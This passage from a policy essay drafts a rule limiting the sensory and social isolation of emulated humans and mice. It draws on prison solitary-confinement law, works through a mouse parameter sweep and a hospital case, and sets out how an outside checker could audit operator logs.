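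Countries treat such breaks differently. Shalev found that Argentina's federal prisons can impose up to 42 days of isolation with a 24-hour interruption, whereas Israel requires seven days between punishments of up to seven days. Yukon, a Canadian territory, allows 15 days, then requires a five-day break, and caps the total at 60 days in any 365. The Ontario inquest jury recommended something close to this, but its cap applied to each calendar year. A prison could therefore use one year's 60 days in the autumn and the next year's in the winter, isolating somebody for 120 days out of 155.

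The law also covers only what the prison service calls Structured Intervention Units. *Hidden solitary* (Mehler Paperny, 2026) reports that the service used observation cells, where staff watch prisoners who may harm themselves, 1,316 times in 2024, up from 859 in 2018. It used "dry cells", which have no plumbing, 291 times in 2024, up from 160 in 2022. These figures don't show that the law pushed people into other cells, because prisons may have had other reasons and some placements were probably short. The service keeps no data on how long prisoners outside the units spend alone. The Advisory Panel heard from a man who spent ten days in a unit's cell before noticing that nobody had approved his transfer there. An operator could similarly avoid a rule on emulations by calling a run "calibration" or "idle", so the rule should define isolation by the input and contact that reach the emulation.

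New York's HALT Act, which limits isolation, avoids part of this problem by applying to any cell where somebody spends more than 17 hours a day, whatever the prison calls it. But it makes an exception for emergencies that affect a whole prison.

In February 2025, guards across the state went on strike without their union's approval, and many wanted the law repealed. The prison department suspended parts of the law, and the deal that ended the strike in March kept some of the law's programme requirements on hold for 90 days. That July a judge ordered the department to stop suspending the law. The department had a real difficulty, because prisoners can't leave their cells safely without supervision. An operator short of staff can pause an emulation instead, so a rule for emulations needs no emergency exception.

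### A draft rule

1. Coverage. The rule applies to every copy of an emulated human from its first run, unless the operator has shown that the model lacks what it would need to suffer. It applies to an emulated animal if isolation harms the species, the model includes the whole brain with the brainstem, and it responds like the original in at least half of an agreed set of disturbance tests. Editing a copy does not exempt it.
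2. Sensory minimum. While awake, the emulation gets at least 50% of its baseline in the amount and variety of input and in how much the input depends on its actions, and variety stays below 200%. It can change or end the input within ten subjective seconds. The program pauses if the input freezes for two subjective seconds.
3. Contact minimum. An emulated person gets two subjective hours a day of contact that is responsive, private, freely chosen and at a matching speed, with at least one regular partner who isn't a copy. An emulated animal gets the company that suits its species, sex and age.
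4. Exceptions. A named person outside the project must approve an exception before it starts, stating the reason, the number of copies and the total subjective hours. Approval expires after 30 wall-clock days. No exception may lift the sensory and contact minimums together, or disable the exit.
5. Time limits. Even with approval, no emulation spends more than 24 subjective hours below the sensory minimum. A person spends at most 15 subjective days or 240 waking hours below the contact minimum, whichever comes first, and at most 60 days in any 365. She then gets one day of recovery for every three alone. A mouse may spend 24 subjective hours alone, once.
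6. Records. The operator logs every run, and missing entries count as zero input and zero contact.
7. Breach. The program pauses the emulation, which may resume only with normal input and company. The operator reports the breach within 72 wall-clock hours and may not use data from the time in breach. After a second breach in a year, the outside approver stops granting exceptions.

The numbers have very different origins:

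| Number | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the disturbance tests | Convenience | A low bar, because a poor copy may still suffer |
| 50% and 200% of baseline; two and ten seconds | Convenience | Nobody has tested where harm begins |
| Two hours of contact a day | Borrowed | The Mandela Rules' 22 hours, and Canada's law |
| 24 hours below the sensory minimum | Evidence, loosely | Open-ended thinking gets worse after about a day, and most soldiers who quit did so on the second or third |
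| 24 hours alone for a mouse | Evidence, loosely | A day alone changes connections in the brain, while two weeks also cause aggression |
| Only one period alone for a mouse | Evidence, loosely | Macaques may find a second one harder |
| 15 days for a person | Borrowed | The Mandela Rules |
| 240 waking hours | Convenience | 15 days of 16 hours |
| 60 days in 365; one recovery day for three alone | Borrowed | Yukon |
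| 30 days until approval expires | Borrowed | American rules for most veterinary exemptions of primates |
| 72 hours to report; two breaches | Borrowed; convenience | European data protection law; none |

Even the figures based on evidence are not thresholds for harm. Researchers tested mice after 24 hours because a day is a convenient length for an experiment, and shorter isolation may also matter. The table should be part of the rule so that nobody later defends 50% as a scientific finding, as people have done with the 15-day limit.

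The approver has to act before the isolation begins, because a review on day 60, like Canada's, would come long after the limit. The program should pause automatically when approval runs out, so that a slow official delays the experiment instead of prolonging the isolation.

### A mouse sweep and a single person

Suppose a laboratory wants to test 200 settings of an emulated female mouse, each on its own copy. The model passes 70% of the disturbance tests, so the rule applies. The copies run at 20 times normal speed, so 24 subjective hours take 72 wall-clock minutes. In a second case, a hospital runs one emulated woman at normal speed and wants to keep visitors away for three days for a memory experiment, because conversations would give her new things to remember. All figures are illustrative.

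| | Mouse sweep | Emulated woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 100 compatible pairs, all day | Two hours each evening with one of four friends or her brother |
| Exception requested | Each copy alone for 24 subjective hours | Three subjective days without visitors |
| Sensory minimum | Applies throughout | Applies throughout |
| Wall-clock time | 72 minutes | 72 hours |
| Total time alone | 200 × 24 = 4,800 hours | 72 hours |
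| Afterwards | Company, and no second period alone | One day of recovery |
| Share of the limit used | All of it | 3 of 15 days, and 3 of 60 for the year |

The mouse laboratory could avoid asking for an exception by running the copies in pairs. That needs no additional mice, but paired mice influence each other, so the 200 results would no longer be independent. If this would ruin the experiment, the approver could first allow only 20 copies to run alone, for a total of 480 hours. Each copy has learned that pressing a lever brings company. Mice also press levers by accident, so the laboratory first checks how often copies in good company press it. Suppose they do so in one run out of 50. If 9 of the 20 isolated copies then press the lever, they probably want to get out of isolation. All the copies started from the same checkpoint, so the other 180 would probably want the same. The laboratory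 therefore has to cancel their runs, which avoids 4,320 hours of isolation.

If a sweep of all 200 copies ran from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. the next day without an automatic stop, the copies would spend a combined 64,000 hours alone, or more than seven years.

The woman's minimum is difficult to meet in ordinary life because two hours of company a day adds up to 730 hours of other people's time a year. That would cost $21,900 if the hospital paid visitors $30 an hour. Suppose her brother falls ill one Sunday, and nobody has visited by eight in the evening. If she agrees, the hospital can pause her until a friend is free at eight on Monday morning. Her subjective Sunday isn't over, so she still gets her two hours in time. If this happened every week, she would fall behind everyone she knows, so the checker should count these pauses too.

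She can end the memory experiment whenever she likes. If she ends it on the second day, the hospital is not allowed to restore her from Friday's checkpoint and try again.

### What an outside checker needs

A checker would need these records for both cases:

- every run, including tests and idle time, with its parent checkpoint, speed changes, pauses and end;
- the sensory measures for every subjective minute, and the time each stretch below a floor began and ended;
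- who met the emulation, for how long and who ended the meeting, with refused offers listed separately;
- every request for the exit and what happened next;
- each approval, with the approver's name, the reason and the expiry date;
- each emulation's isolation clock, and the project's total.

These records take little storage space. Recording five senses in 200 mice once a minute for a day (1,440 minutes) produces 1.44 million readings of each measure, or about 12 megabytes at eight bytes per reading.

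An operator may not keep such records unless somebody insists. In July 2026 Canada's Federal Court ruled on excessive heat in a women's prison, including its Structured Intervention Unit. The Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies' *Federal Court Finds Heat in Edmonton Prison's Secure Unit and SIU "Excessive"* (2026), a press release from the side that won, reports that the court called the prison service's failure to log temperatures "unreasonable" and ordered it to start logging them. The draft therefore counts missing entries as zero, so that an operator gains nothing by losing a log.

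To stop an operator from rewriting old log entries, each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry. Changing an entry would then alter every later code, and the checker can detect this if the operator sends it the newest code every minute. This doesn't help if the entries were false from the start, so the checker's own software should measure the signals where they enter the emulated brain.

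The operator could also leave a run out of the log. Panel members visiting Canadian units sometimes counted more prisoners than the official records showed, and a checker can similarly compare the log with computing bills. Suppose one mouse copy needs 50 processors for 72 minutes, which is 60 processor-hours, and the whole sweep should use 12,000. If the data centre billed 18,000, the operator has to explain the extra 6,000, which is enough to run another 100 mice.

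To check a suspicious period, the checker should replay the virtual world with the brain's recorded output, without running the brain, because rerunning it would put another copy through the isolation. If ten of the 200 runs are faulty, replaying 20 at random gives about a 66% chance of finding at least one faulty run.

### Harm that stays within the rule

An operator could obey every clause and still treat an emulation badly. The woman's virtual flat might be full of varied sounds that she finds frightening. She might spend the fourteen waking hours between visits on tedious work. The hospital could keep her input at 51% of baseline for ten years without breaching the minimum, but nobody has studied what that would do to her.

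Her social contact could also be poor. If all her visitors work for the hospital, she may choose freely among them and still have nobody she trusts enough to complain to. A friend may stop coming because the operator switched off the friend's emulation, and a replacement would satisfy the contact minimum the next day, while she was still grieving. An error in the model could also leave her lonely whoever she was with, without the log showing any problem.

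With the mice, the risk comes from the number of copies, because each new copy starts with no recorded time alone. A careless approver could allow 10,000 copies, which at 24 hours each would bring the project's total to 240,000 hours alone. The draft sets no maximum for that total because a reasonable figure depends on the experiment's purpose. If an approver grants nearly every request, as Canada's reviewers mostly let isolation continue, the limit for each mouse does little to reduce the total.

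Adding a clause for each of these problems would make the rule longer without covering the next problem. A general duty of care would be more useful, enforced by somebody who regularly talks to the woman in private, or watches the mice, and can order a pause even when every measured requirement is met. That person's judgement will sometimes be wrong, so it should only add protection above the minimum.
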